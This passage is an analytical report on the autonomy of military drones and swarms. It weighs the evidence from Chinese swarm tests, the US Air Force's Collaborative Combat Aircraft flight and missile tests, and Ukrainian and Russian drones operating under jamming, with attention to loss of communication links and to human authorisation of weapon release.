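The same university has tested swarms before and published some of its research on them. UAS Vision's *Chinese University Flies a Swarm of Fixed-Wing Drones* covers an earlier reconnaissance test there. A former head of the university's engineering institute said the team had prepared for nine months and sometimes made a hundred test flights in a day. Professor Shen Lincheng, who led the work, also co-wrote *Coordinated flight control of miniature fixed-wing UAV swarms* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2019). The paper sets out control methods and experiments for small aircraft like those in the displays, and ten of its eleven authors worked at the university. This makes the 2026 claim more credible, though nobody has shown that the television swarm used those methods.

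A scientific paper can establish much more about a swarm's autonomy than a display can. *Swarm of micro flying robots in the wild* (2022) reports another Chinese experiment, in which Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University flew ten palm-sized quadcopters through a bamboo forest without satellite positioning or an existing map. Each drone used its own camera and computer to map the trees around it, estimate its position and plan a path, which it broadcast by radio so that the others could avoid it. In other trials, the drones held a formation among obstacles, and several followed a walking person together, so that when a tree blocked one drone's view, another could still supply the person's position.

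The drones could not have been flying a scripted route, because nobody had given them the positions of the trees. The design also rules out control from the ground, since all the computing took place on board. Zhou and colleagues published their method, its mathematics and comparisons with other planners, so other engineers can check the claims or run the software.

Ten slow quadcopters in a forest are very different from 200 fixed-wing aircraft under attack. The drones chose their own paths to goals set by people, and they still relied on radio to share their plans. The paper is strong evidence that onboard coordination works on real hardware, but the experiment was not designed to test how well it would work against an enemy's jammer.

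### Reasons for confidence and for doubt

People who consider the displays real progress point to the hardware and the growing number of drones. The Perdix project made its first air drop in 2014, flew a swarm of 20 drones in 2015 and flew 103 a year later. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directed Duke University's robotics program at the time, said in Air & Space Magazine's *Drones Swarm Like Gnats in Navy Video* that the test mattered because it happened at all, given the hostility toward drones. In CBS News' *Capturing the swarm*, Martin said it was "not just a drone stunt" but a real test for a real program.

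The Perdix and Chinese displays are good evidence of engineering and institutional progress. A useful swarm requires launching a hundred aircraft, keeping them from colliding and getting a navy to take part, and none of these was certain beforehand. The number of aircraft is also some evidence about the radios, because Cummings saw bandwidth as the practical limit on a swarm's size. It is much weaker evidence about how the aircraft make decisions, since light shows used more drones than any of these swarms.

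The best argument for doubt is that the organizations that ran the flights also chose what the public saw. The War Zone's *60 Minutes Does an Infomercial On Drone Swarms For The Pentagon* criticized the Perdix broadcast for not consulting experts independent of the Pentagon. Its writer suspected that the military had more advanced swarms in secret, however, so the criticism was more of the reporting than of the technology. Atherton called Perdix a breakthrough for autonomy, but noted that the drones' own decisions appeared limited to where they flew, and wondered how much human control the process involved.

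The Chinese review *Interference management for UAV swarms* (2025) finds that interference disrupts swarms' communication, sensing and control together, which still limits their use where reliability matters. The review counts sensor errors and bad weather as interference alongside radio noise, so some of these problems would remain without jamming. In CBS News' *Drone swarms*, Oleksandr Kamyshin, the architect of Ukraine's drone program, said that Ukraine and Russia were both close to AI-enabled swarms but "none got there yet".

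## Flight tests and purchase of Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is now buying aircraft that would put collaborative autonomy into regular service. Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters and carry extra missiles and sensors for them. In June 2026 the service awarded production contracts for two designs, and it expects to choose their mission autonomy about a year later. Since the contract awards, the aircraft have fired missiles, taken orders from a fighter pilot and flown as a group. However, neither the Air Force nor its contractors seem to have announced a test with the communications link deliberately cut.

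### Skyborg and the plan for 1,000 aircraft

The program grew partly out of Skyborg, an Air Force Research Laboratory project to develop one autonomy package for several kinds of inexpensive uncrewed jet. In April 2021 the laboratory flew the software for about two hours on a Kratos Mako, a small jet based on a target drone. The software followed navigation commands and stayed within its programmed boundaries while people monitored it from the ground and air. In June the laboratory flew the software on General Atomics' larger Avenger, which the company had used as a stand-in for Skyborg in its 2020 flight with CODE. In October the laboratory flew two Avengers together.

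Skyborg's flights mostly tested basic flying, so they provide little evidence about combat. They did support the project's main idea, that the Air Force could develop software once and move it between aircraft from different manufacturers.

The Air Force then moved from research to buying a fleet. In 2023 an official described a notional plan for 1,000 CCAs, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). That number assumed two CCAs for each of about 500 advanced fighters. In 2024 the service gave design contracts to five companies, then narrowed the field to General Atomics and Anduril, a newer defense company. General Atomics built the YFQ-42A, now called Vengeance, and Anduril built the YFQ-44A, called Fury. The Air Force calls this first generation Increment 1.

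### Software that the Air Force buys separately

The Air Force calls its approach "software sold separately", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The manufacturer supplies the aircraft and its flight software, and another company may write the mission autonomy software.

The two kinds of software connect through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard. With a standard of this kind, the aircraft reports its position, fuel, weapons and sensor data in an agreed format. The mission software sends back commands in the same format, such as a new heading or a radar search of a certain area. The flight software works out how to move the control surfaces, and it can reject a command that would overstress the aircraft. The company that writes the tactics therefore doesn't need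 to know the aircraft's aerodynamics.

The Air Force wants to avoid vendor lock, in which only the original supplier can change a system and the customer has to accept its price. Under the A-GRA standard, it hopes to put the best algorithms on any compliant aircraft, whoever wrote them, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. In early 2026 it tested the standard on two aircraft, each flying with one outside company's program. The YFQ-42A used Sidekick, from Collins Aerospace, and the YFQ-44A used Hivemind, from Shield AI. A stricter test would put both programs on the same aircraft and compare them.

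General Atomics had come closer to that a year earlier with Avenger. The company's *GA-ASI Flies Government Reference Autonomy Stack at Orange Flag 25-1* (2025) describes a February 2025 test at Edwards Air Force Base, California, in which General Atomics switched between autonomy programs in flight over a satellite link. The government's program flew the aircraft in practice air-to-air engagements, and Shield AI's program handled what the company called "safe administrative phases of flight". The test showed that an aircraft can change programs in the air, but not that one program could take over the other's part of a fight.

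Swapping software in flight requires a working communications link, so an aircraft that loses contact keeps the program it already has. An aircraft that accepts new software by radio also needs a reliable way to reject software sent by an enemy.

Frequent updates also make testing harder. Shield AI expects that the Air Force will eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, which relays a Defense News report. To be 95% confident that a fault occurs on fewer than one flight in 100, testers need about 300 flights in a row without it. Each new version restarts that count unless testers can show that the change does not affect the fault. Keeping flight and mission software separate should limit most retesting to tactics, but tactics include what the aircraft does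 after it loses its link.

### First flights and a crash

General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew on August 27, 2025, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Takes to Air for Flight Testing*. Videos showed little more than the take-off, and a company spokesman said only that the aircraft had gone up to altitude and flown "for some amount of time", according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *CCA Moves Force Multiplication & Affordable Mass Closer to Reality*. Anduril's YFQ-44A first flew in late October. The company's insistence on semi-autonomous software had delayed that flight by months, according to Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*.

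These first flights tested the aircraft and its flight software. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*, the YFQ-42A later took off and landed by itself at the push of a button, again without its mission software.

Mission software had flown on both aircraft by February 2026. DefenseScoop reported that the companies switched on an "autonomy mode" on the YFQ-42A with an operator on the ground. Hivemind's first flight on the YFQ-44A was over the Mojave Desert and included handling mid-mission updates, according to *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026). These updates are orders or information sent after take-off, so this part of the test needed a working link.

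In the spring, an Air Force unit that experiments with CCAs took over a YFQ-44A for daily flights at Edwards. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*, this was the first time the service's own operators, rather than engineers or test pilots, had independent control of a prototype. The operators loaded weapons, started the automatic taxi and take-off, and gave the aircraft tasks in flight. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* presents the exercise as a way to shape tactics early. It was useful for that, but it was not designed to measure how well the autonomy worked.

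In April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from a General Atomics-owned airport in California. The company said the crash happened because the autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*. An autopilot uses these values to decide how far to move the control surfaces, so a wrong value can make it correct too much or too little. General Atomics changed the software and resumed flying in May, after about six weeks. No other CCA crash appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

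The fault was in the flight software, which mission software from another company would not have replaced. It also concerned weight and balance, which change during a mission. Firing an AIM-120, the air-to-air missile that both aircraft carry, immediately removes about 160 kilograms.

### The production contracts of June 2026

On June 17 the Air Force awarded General Atomics and Anduril contracts to finish engineering work and begin production. The contracts cover the first three batches, and the Air Force expects at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase, said the price was classified but the program was meeting or beating its goal of one-third of an F-35's cost, or about $30 million. He said the April crash had not affected the decision.

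The Air Force had not yet ordered a specific number from either company. Helfrich said the service would award the first batch once Congress approved the 2027 budget, and that each company's share would depend partly on how fast it could deliver. The Air Force requested $996.5 million in that budget to buy CCAs, enough for at most 33 aircraft at $30 million each, and fewer if some of the money goes to spare parts and ground equipment.

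The Air Force is choosing the mission autonomy more slowly. Six companies have six-year agreements that make them eligible to supply it. In June, three of them, Anduril, Shield AI and Collins, received six-month contracts to bring their programs as close as possible to what the service needs for initial operational capability, the first stage at which a unit can use a system in operations. The Air Force then plans to keep one or two companies for another six months and choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It can still order from any of the six, and after three years it plans a large fly-off to decide whether to change suppliers. Defense One reported that a supplier will receive its full license fee only if crews find that the software meets their needs.

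By June, the Air Force could therefore assess the aircraft with more confidence than the autonomy software. Both aircraft had flown, carried inert missiles and run another company's mission software through the reference architecture, but neither had fired a missile. Later flights with Hivemind show how the aircraft behave with that software. If the Air Force chooses software from Collins or Anduril instead, it will have to test again how the aircraft behave in combat and after losing their communications link.

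There is a good argument for buying the aircraft before the autonomy software is finished. Factories need years to build 150 jets, while programmers can change software in weeks, so waiting for finished software would leave the Air Force without aircraft to run it on. But the airframe fixes things that matter a great deal under jamming, such as where the antennas sit, how much computing power is on board and how much electricity the radios can draw. If the winning software needs a better antenna to keep two CCAs in contact, the Air Force will have to modify the aircraft. It expects to refit them with different equipment for different missions, which reduces the problem, but the changes would still cost money.

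The overall goal has stayed at 1,000 aircraft, but the Air Force has raised its target for Increment 1 and added one for 2032:

| When stated | Plan |
|---|---|
| 2023 | A notional 1,000 aircraft, two for each of about 500 fighters |
| Before the 2026 contracts | More than 100 Increment 1 aircraft ordered over five years |
| June 2026 | At least 150 delivered by the end of the decade |
| By October 2026 | 500 combat-ready by 2032, within an overall fleet of 1,000 |

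To meet the last two goals, the Air Force would have to add about 350 aircraft in two or three years, more than twice as many as in the first phase. Some would presumably come from Increment 2. Nine companies are competing for that increment, and the Air Force is still working out its requirements.

The Congressional Research Service also reported that officials hoped crews would train mostly in simulators, so that the aircraft would fly less and cost less to maintain. Fewer flights would mean fewer chances to discover rare faults, including those that appear only when a real radio link fails in real weather.

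### Two missiles fired at digital targets

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 at a digital target, according to the U.S. Air Force, which stressed that people kept oversight of weapon release. Stassis reported in Military Times that the test took place at Edwards and called it an "end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike". "Beyond-line-of-sight" usually describes a radio link that reaches past the horizon through a satellite or another aircraft, but here it may describe the distance to the target.

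A digital, or constructive, target is a track in the data that does not correspond to a real aircraft. An AIM-120 normally flies toward the target's predicted position, receives corrections from the launching side and switches on its own radar for the last part of the flight. Firing at a digital target can test most of the steps before the radar switches on, including passing target data to the missile, approving the shot and separating the missile safely from the aircraft. It cannot test whether the missile would find a real aircraft, because the missile's radar has nothing to detect. It also cannot test whether the software would pick the right aircraft out of a crowded sky, because the testers supplied the target.

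The YFQ-42A did the same over the Mojave Desert in November, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026). It fired from an internal bay, whereas the YFQ-44A carries its missiles outside. An internal bay makes an aircraft harder to see on radar, but the missile has to pass through an open door into fast-moving air, so this was a harder test of the hardware. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (Indian Defense News, 2026) reports that earlier flights with inert missiles had checked the aircraft's handling and its response to an operator's commands.

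Both shots are good evidence that the aircraft can carry and launch a missile. They provide very little evidence about its autonomy, because a remotely piloted aircraft could have done the same. American crews have fired missiles from Predators since 2001.

### Orders from an F-22

In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed one YFQ-44A in flight, the clearest public example of how a CCA receives a task. The pilot sent high-level tactical commands, according to Airforce Technology. Software on board the YFQ-44A turned each command into maneuvers and simulated combat in real time. The Air Force did not disclose the maneuvers, the combat tasks or the software. Shield AI later said the software was Hivemind, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*.

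With a high-level command, the pilot sets the task and the CCA works out how to do it. To have a CCA guard the northern side, for example, the pilot might select "patrol" on a cockpit display and mark an area, and the datalink would carry perhaps a few hundred bytes. The mission software would choose a racetrack pattern, a height and a radar setting, and the flight software would fly the pattern. If an enemy aircraft appeared, the CCA might turn to keep it on radar and report it without waiting to be told. A pilot flying the CCA by remote control would have to send corrections many times a second and could hardly fly his own aircraft at the same time.

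General Atomics had already tested this arrangement with its Avenger drone. An F-22 pilot controlled one in October 2025, and *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a later test in which an F-35 controlled one. Anduril's aircraft had also flown beside F-35s by September 2026, but the company was still working toward a true teaming demonstration, according to Newdick (2026) in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*. The new element in October 2026 was a fighter pilot giving orders to an aircraft that the Air Force is buying.

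The flight involved one pilot and one CCA, while the original plan assumed two CCAs for each fighter. Neither Airforce Technology nor Stassis reports how busy the pilot was. A pilot with one CCA always knows which aircraft will respond, but when there are two, either the pilot chooses or the aircraft divide the work between them, at which point the software becomes collaborative.

Ground crews, as well as pilots, will give CCAs orders. In July the Air Force's experimental unit took the YFQ-44A to Creech Air Force Base, Nevada, for a multi-day exercise in distributed operations, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. In August the Air Force tested prototypes of a portable ground station, which it calls a Command and Control Enclave, with five companies at a base in Ohio. Crews at small, scattered bases could launch a CCA and hand control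 to a fighter pilot. Jamming during any handover could leave the aircraft with nobody in control, so it also needs a rule for that situation.

### Flying as a group

Shield AI said in November that several CCAs had flown in formation under Hivemind's control on October 26 and practiced tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, called the flight a first for the program. UA.News reported that Shield AI did not say how many aircraft took part or which model they were. "Several" may mean two, the number of small Firejet target drones that Shield AI had flown together in 2024.

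This is the most relevant of the 2026 tests to collaborative autonomy, but the least informative. As with the Perdix and Chinese displays, a script, control from the ground or onboard coordination could each produce this kind of flight. Shield AI's word "collaborative" suggests onboard coordination, but the company was competing for the software contract at the time and had an incentive to choose a flattering word. A useful account would include which aircraft made which decisions, and what happened to the plan when one of them changed course.

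The Air Force planned a larger trial, Emerald Flag, for December 2026. It would be the first large exercise for CCAs and a new opportunity to see how they work with crewed aircraft, according to *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026). Both designs were due to take part. With many radios transmitting at once, the exercise should be a harder test of the links than a flight over an empty range, even without deliberate jamming.

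### A Navy aircraft that follows a timetable

The Navy has its own plans for CCAs and has tested them with surrogates. In August 2025, at a range in California, it flew Hivemind on a BQM-177A, a fast target drone that normally imitates cruise missiles, with the operator's controls in a live/virtual/constructive setting, according to Defense Daily's *Shield AI Flies Hivemind Autonomy Pilot Software On Airbus, Kratos Target Drones*. A later demonstration there focused on coordinating crewed and uncrewed platforms, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Navy advances collaborative combat aircraft with AI-enabled autonomous manned-unmanned flight test*.

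In September 2026 the Navy tested a different way of giving an uncrewed aircraft a task. According to Ceder (2026) in Military Times, planners wrote a mission specifying "what to do and when to do it", sent it to an Avenger, and watched the aircraft carry it out. The feature, Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning, connects the tools Navy crews already use to plan strikes with the software on an uncrewed aircraft.

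A preplanned mission is less flexible than a stream of orders from an F-22 pilot, but it should hold up better when the link fails. The aircraft has the whole plan on board, while a CCA that relies on a pilot's orders has only the latest one. Other crews in the strike also know where the aircraft should be at each minute, even if they can't talk to it. The two methods could work together, with the planned mission as the fallback and the pilot's directives as changes to it. The aircraft would then need a rule for when to drop an old directive and return to the timetable.

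The table shows the conditions of each test that matter most when a link is lost. "Not given" means the published accounts cited here do not specify the condition.

| Test | Uncrewed aircraft flying | Threat or target | Link to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avenger with two programs, February 2025 | One | Air-to-air engagements, type of opponent not given | In use, by satellite |
| Hivemind on the YFQ-44A, February 2026 | One | None reported | In use for updates |
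| First missile, July 2026 | One YFQ-44A | Digital | Presumably in use for weapon release |
| Navy mission plan, September 2026 | One Avenger | None reported | Not given |
| Orders from an F-22, October 2026 | One YFQ-44A | Simulated combat | In use for orders |
| Formation flight, October 2026 | Several, number not given | Not given | Not given |
| Second missile, November 2026 | One YFQ-42A | Digital | Not given |

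### After the link fails

The strongest public claims about how CCA software performs when communications are lost come from its suppliers. Shield AI (2026) said that Hivemind can reroute around no-fly zones, respond to unexpected conditions and complete missions "without human intervention". Airforce Technology's *Shield AI demonstrates multi-jet autonomy flights using Hivemind* (2024) describes Hivemind as needing no satellite navigation, waypoints or communications to make decisions. Shield AI also reported that a single Airbus target drone in Norway tracked another aircraft with Hivemind in "permissive and degraded environments", but it didn't specify what was degraded.

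It is plausible that each aircraft can decide for itself, since the software runs on board. The claim is much weaker for groups. In the 2024 test, the two Firejets coordinated by communicating with each other, so the test did not show what they would do if a jammer cut that link too. Completing a mission without human intervention also differs from completing it without human contact, because a person who is still in contact can step in if the mission goes wrong.

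If an F-22 pilot orders a CCA to patrol 80 kilometers ahead and jamming then cuts the link, the CCA could keep patrolling. The pilot would expect this for the first few minutes, but the CCA might go on guarding an area that the fighters had left. It could instead fly home on a preloaded route, but then an enemy could remove the fighter's escort by jamming alone. It could also fly back toward the F-22 to restore contact, but at 900 kilometers an hour, the fighter could be 150 kilometers from its last known position within ten minutes. The returning CCA would also be an armed jet approaching friendly aircraft without answering its radio, and it might lead the enemy to a fighter that depends on staying hidden.

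A sensible design would probably combine these. For example, the aircraft could patrol for five minutes, then fly to a meeting point that the pilot chose before take-off. The right patrol time depends on the mission, so someone has to set it each time and the pilot has to remember it. The Air Force may well have settled such rules already and have good reason to keep them secret, since an enemy who knew the meeting point could wait there.

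The Air Force could test how Collaborative Combat Aircraft behave without communications, and it wouldn't need much new equipment. CODE's testers cut off aircraft in flight by deleting their messages on board, and the same method would work on a YFQ-44A. In the most useful test, an F-22 pilot would give the aircraft a directive, and testers would cut the link and then add a simulated enemy that makes the directive a bad idea.

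### Who decides to fire

The Air Force describes its CCAs as semi-autonomous and says people will authorize weapon release. This fits the definition in Directive 3000.09, under which a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Air Force's summary of the July test uses the looser term "human oversight", which could mean either that a person approves each shot or that a person watches and can stop one.

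The difference matters when the link becomes unreliable. If a person must approve each shot, a CCA that loses contact can't fire at anything new, the same limit that applied to DBM's uncrewed aircraft. Air combat leaves little time to restore the link. Two jets flying toward each other at 1,000 kilometers an hour get about 17 kilometers closer in 30 seconds, so a short burst of jamming at the right moment could decide which side fires first. If a person only has to be able to stop a shot, a CCA that loses contact can still fire, and no one can stop it.

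As a compromise, the pilot could approve a target before the link fails. The CCA would then have to keep track of that aircraft. If the approved target crossed paths with another aircraft on radar, the software might follow the wrong one afterward and still record the shot as authorized. Testers could learn more about the practical value of human approval by measuring how often this happens with simulated targets than from either missile test.

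There is a reasonable case for keeping the strict rule despite this drawback. Large numbers of CCAs could still help a fighter as sensors and decoys, and a nearby pilot is much more likely to keep the link than an operator at a distant base. The rule will be hardest to keep if the Air Force wants CCAs to fly far ahead of their fighters, where the missiles would be most useful and the link weakest.

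### What independent reviewers have examined

Nearly all the evidence on CCAs comes from the Air Force and its suppliers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits weapon programs for Congress, did not review CCA individually in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026), which covers 104 programs and other major purchases. The report did find that 18 of the 40 programs that entered a fast-track purchasing route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, which GAO linked to slower delivery. CCA may not follow that route, but its mission autonomy is also still in development, and the Air Force has already committed to the aircraft.

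The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March. The fiscal year it covers ended on September 30, 2025, five weeks after the YFQ-42A's first flight, which was too early for the report to evaluate any CCA flights with mission software. In the introduction, Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, wrote that the department needs significant and sustained investment in its test ranges and equipment to imitate new threats for tests, including those in the electromagnetic spectrum, where jamming takes place.

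In 2025 the House Armed Services Committee called for a briefing on the interfaces that CCA operators would use, and its Senate counterpart asked whether the Air Force's experimental unit duplicated other testing, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). CRS also suggested that Congress consider the risks and benefits of relying more heavily on autonomy, and whether the Air Force has planned adequately for testing CCAs in large numbers.

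## Drones used under jamming in war

Drones in Ukraine routinely encounter jamming that American test ranges need investment to imitate. Russian and Ukrainian forces have both attacked control links and satellite navigation since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Most drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera, often straight into the target with explosives aboard. They are much cheaper and simpler than the aircraft in DARPA's programs, and few of them cooperate with one another, but the jamming they face comes from an enemy trying to make them fail.

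### Finishing an attack without the pilot

In the most common form of wartime autonomy, a person chooses the target and the drone flies the last part of the approach alone. Russia and Ukraine both use attack drones this way, according to The Aviationist's *UK Successfully Test-fired Three Low-Cost, Deep-Strike Weapons Intended for Ukraine* (2026).

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, describes how a pilot hands an attack over to software. The pilot flies to the area and searches the video for a target. When the pilot finds one, such as a truck, they flip a switch and the software draws a box around it. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame while another steers. If a jammer near the truck then cuts the link, the attack continues.

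The drone therefore flies toward a single object that a pilot picked moments earlier. At 100 kilometers an hour, a drone that locks on from 500 meters away arrives in 18 seconds, so the scene has far less time to change than during the hours that Harpy can spend searching. But if a bus stopped beside the truck in those seconds, the drone would keep flying toward the truck, even though a pilot with a working link could steer it away.

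Jamming can also begin before the pilot has found a target. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems, the pilot can lock the drone's height, speed and direction so that it flies through the jammed area. Once the drone is past the jamming, the pilot still needs the link back to choose the target.

CSIS reports that onboard guidance raises the share of attacks that hit from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that units can use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These claims are roughly consistent, since a unit needs an average of 1.3 drones per hit at a 75% hit rate and 6.7 at 15%. Both claims come from interviews. Several military organizations and companies agreed on the hit rates, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they were all repeating the same estimate. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots hit 30–50% of the time without onboard guidance.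 If the best crews got it first, the real gain might be from 40% to 75%, which is less than double.

Better evidence came in September 2026, when Ukraine's defense ministry and Brave1, a defense technology cluster, tested seven companies' modules in the same scenario. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly 2 kilometers, lock onto a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting it at least twice in three attempts. A module that hits half the time would pass this test half the time, so one pass is weak evidence about one product. But if all seven modules were that poor, the chance of six or more passing would be only 6%.

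The ministry did not mention jamming in that test, or any comparison with pilots flying the same course by hand. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported that in another 2026 trial, drones from eight manufacturers flew missions of up to 25 kilometers under several kinds of electronic warfare, including jamming. It said that "certain solutions" completed the full test but did not say how many. Those drones may have resisted jamming with better radios instead of autonomy.

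Ukraine uses the same arrangement against Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at its cities. Once an operator has locked onto a Shahed, the interceptor flies to it on its own, which helps in jamming and bad weather, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026). Limiting the type of target works unusually well here because civil airliners have not flown over Ukraine since the invasion and the most likely lookalikes are Ukraine's own drones. Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov described the systems Ukraine is scaling up as already effective in combat, according to Defence Industry Europe, but his ministry buys them.

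### Longer flights without a pilot

Ukraine's long-range attack drones have to cross a belt of Russian electronic warfare about 60 kilometers wide along the border, according to CSIS. Planners usually load a route of more than 1,000 waypoints, or about one every 1.25 kilometers on a 1,250-kilometer flight. Software keeps the drone on course by comparing what it sees with stored satellite and terrain data. The route is fixed, as in the simplest tasking of the reconnaissance aircraft, and analysts make most of the decisions before take-off.

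An operator of one such drone, the Lyutyi, told CSIS that a mission plan runs to 15 or 20 pages and covers the flight minute by minute. The operator still flies most of the final approach by hand. Ukrainian officials declined to explain how the link works at that distance.

In 2024, Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft against seven jammers on a Ukrainian range. Ukrainian forces then flew a V-BAT 95 kilometers into contested territory, where it found a Russian air defense battery and sent back coordinates for a successful rocket strike. The company's Hivemind software, which later flew American uncrewed jets, had the narrower job of estimating the aircraft's position without satellite navigation. The crew received the coordinates, so the communications link was working when the aircraft reported the target. This account comes from Shield AI, whose engineers supported the flight.

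The strongest Russian example is the V2U, a strike drone that Ukrainian forces intercepted near Pokrovsk in October 2025. *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, published by the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner, describes it as identifying and selecting targets independently. If that is right, the people who prepared the V2U chose a type of target and presumably an area, but nobody approved the particular vehicle it would hit. Wreckage could show which sensors and computer the drone carried, and would be firmer evidence of them than an advertisement, but it could not show how often V2Us hit the right target. Ukrainians also have a reason to stress the danger when they ask allies for help.

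Frontliner also dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed with a camera, an AI module and radio control to June 19, 2025. This is weaker evidence of autonomous targeting, since a person may have picked the target by radio. In 2026 Russia unveiled the Geran-4, which Frontliner says detects and strikes targets by itself.

Ukrainian companies are working toward similar weapons. CSIS describes software from ZIR System that recognizes tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Soldiers also use these vehicles in this war, so limiting the types of target may do little to protect civilians on the same road. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone sent 200 kilometers on its own could go wrong on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians.

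### A cable in place of the radio

Both sides also steer some drones through a fiber-optic cable, a thin glass thread that unwinds behind the drone and carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio link to jam. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reported that countermeasures were already in development.

A drone connected to its pilot by a cable doesn't need a goal of its own. Until just before impact, the pilot can look again at a suspected decoy or call off the attack to spare a bus. This comes closer to the supervision the Red Cross wants than any of the autonomous weapons do. However, the drone has to carry the spool and can't fly farther than its cable. Each drone also needs its own pilot, which limits how many can fly at once. If the cable snaps, the pilot loses the link.

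Fiber-optic drones could also help researchers measure how well guidance software works. Comparing them with ordinary radio-controlled drones in the same sector would show how many hits jamming prevents, and comparing them with guided drones would show how much the software improves on a human pilot with a perfect link. Nobody seems to have published either comparison.

### Small groups that divide a task

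The best-documented use of cooperating drones in combat involves Swarmer, a Ukrainian software company. In a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, a senior Ukrainian officer described a common mission with one reconnaissance drone and two small bombers. The reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian trench, and the drones decide among themselves which bomber attacks first and when. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, says they also adapt if one runs out of battery.

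The officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that others had used up to eight. Kupriienko said the company had tested it with 25 drones. Three people run a three-drone mission that would otherwise take nine people. That is still one person per drone, so the software will free many more people only if the same crew can handle larger groups. Early on, the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network.

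An operator gives the drones a zone to search and "the command to engage" when they spot an enemy position. It is unclear whether the command comes before take-off or after the operator has seen the position. Only in the first case could the drones attack after losing contact with the operator. Swarmer says that a human ultimately decides whether to fire, which is consistent with either case. The Journal did not describe a mission in which jamming had cut the drones off from their operator or from each other, so its account is good evidence that drones divide tasks in combat, but not that they do so after a network partition.

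The evidence about Swarmer's operations comes from the company and one unnamed officer. Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organization, said the operations fell short of what many would call a full swarm, though even limited teaming would be impressive. CSIS had reported earlier in 2025 that Ukraine had run only small experiments and had not yet fielded true swarms. According to the officer, Swarmer's drones were already flying combat missions at that time. The people CSIS interviewed may not have known about these missions, or may not have counted three drones as a swarm.

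In 2021, Israeli military officials told local media that a swarm of small drones had worked together to locate, identify and attack militants in Gaza, according to the Journal. The military doesn't appear to have discussed swarming since, and it declined to comment. Some experts suspect problems with the technology, but secrecy would explain the silence equally well. The Journal did not report how many drones took part or how they coordinated.

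| Case | Goal after losing contact | Who set the goal | Number of aircraft | Who supplied the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with onboard guidance | Hit the locked object | Pilot, moments earlier | One | Makers, military units and the defense ministry |
| Lyutyi | Follow the loaded route, with a mainly manual final approach | Mission planners | Not given | An operator and an industry representative |
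| V2U | Find and hit a target it selects | Whoever prepared it | One intercepted | Ukrainian forces |
| Fiber-optic drone | None, since the pilot stays in contact | Pilot | One | Observers of both sides |
| Swarmer's software | Search a zone, and possibly attack | Operator | Usually three, up to eight | The company and an unnamed officer |
| Israeli swarm in Gaza | Not given | Not given | Not given | Israeli military |

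### Why wartime reports mislead

Drone makers have strong reasons to exaggerate. More than 200 Ukrainian companies produce AI drones, and the six that passed the September test were recommended for government purchase, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). Armed forces exaggerate too. In the fall of 2023, both Russia and Ukraine boasted of drones that tracked targets with AI, but expert analysis later suggested that neither country's tracking worked well enough for war, according to Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t*. As late as June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) concluded that AI had not yet revolutionized the battlefield.

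Guidance software has spread since then, but the published numbers don't show how well it works. Ukraine's defense ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It gave neither the starting number nor the number of attempts. If units had flown twenty times as many guided drones, a tenfold rise in hits would mean each drone had become half as likely to hit.

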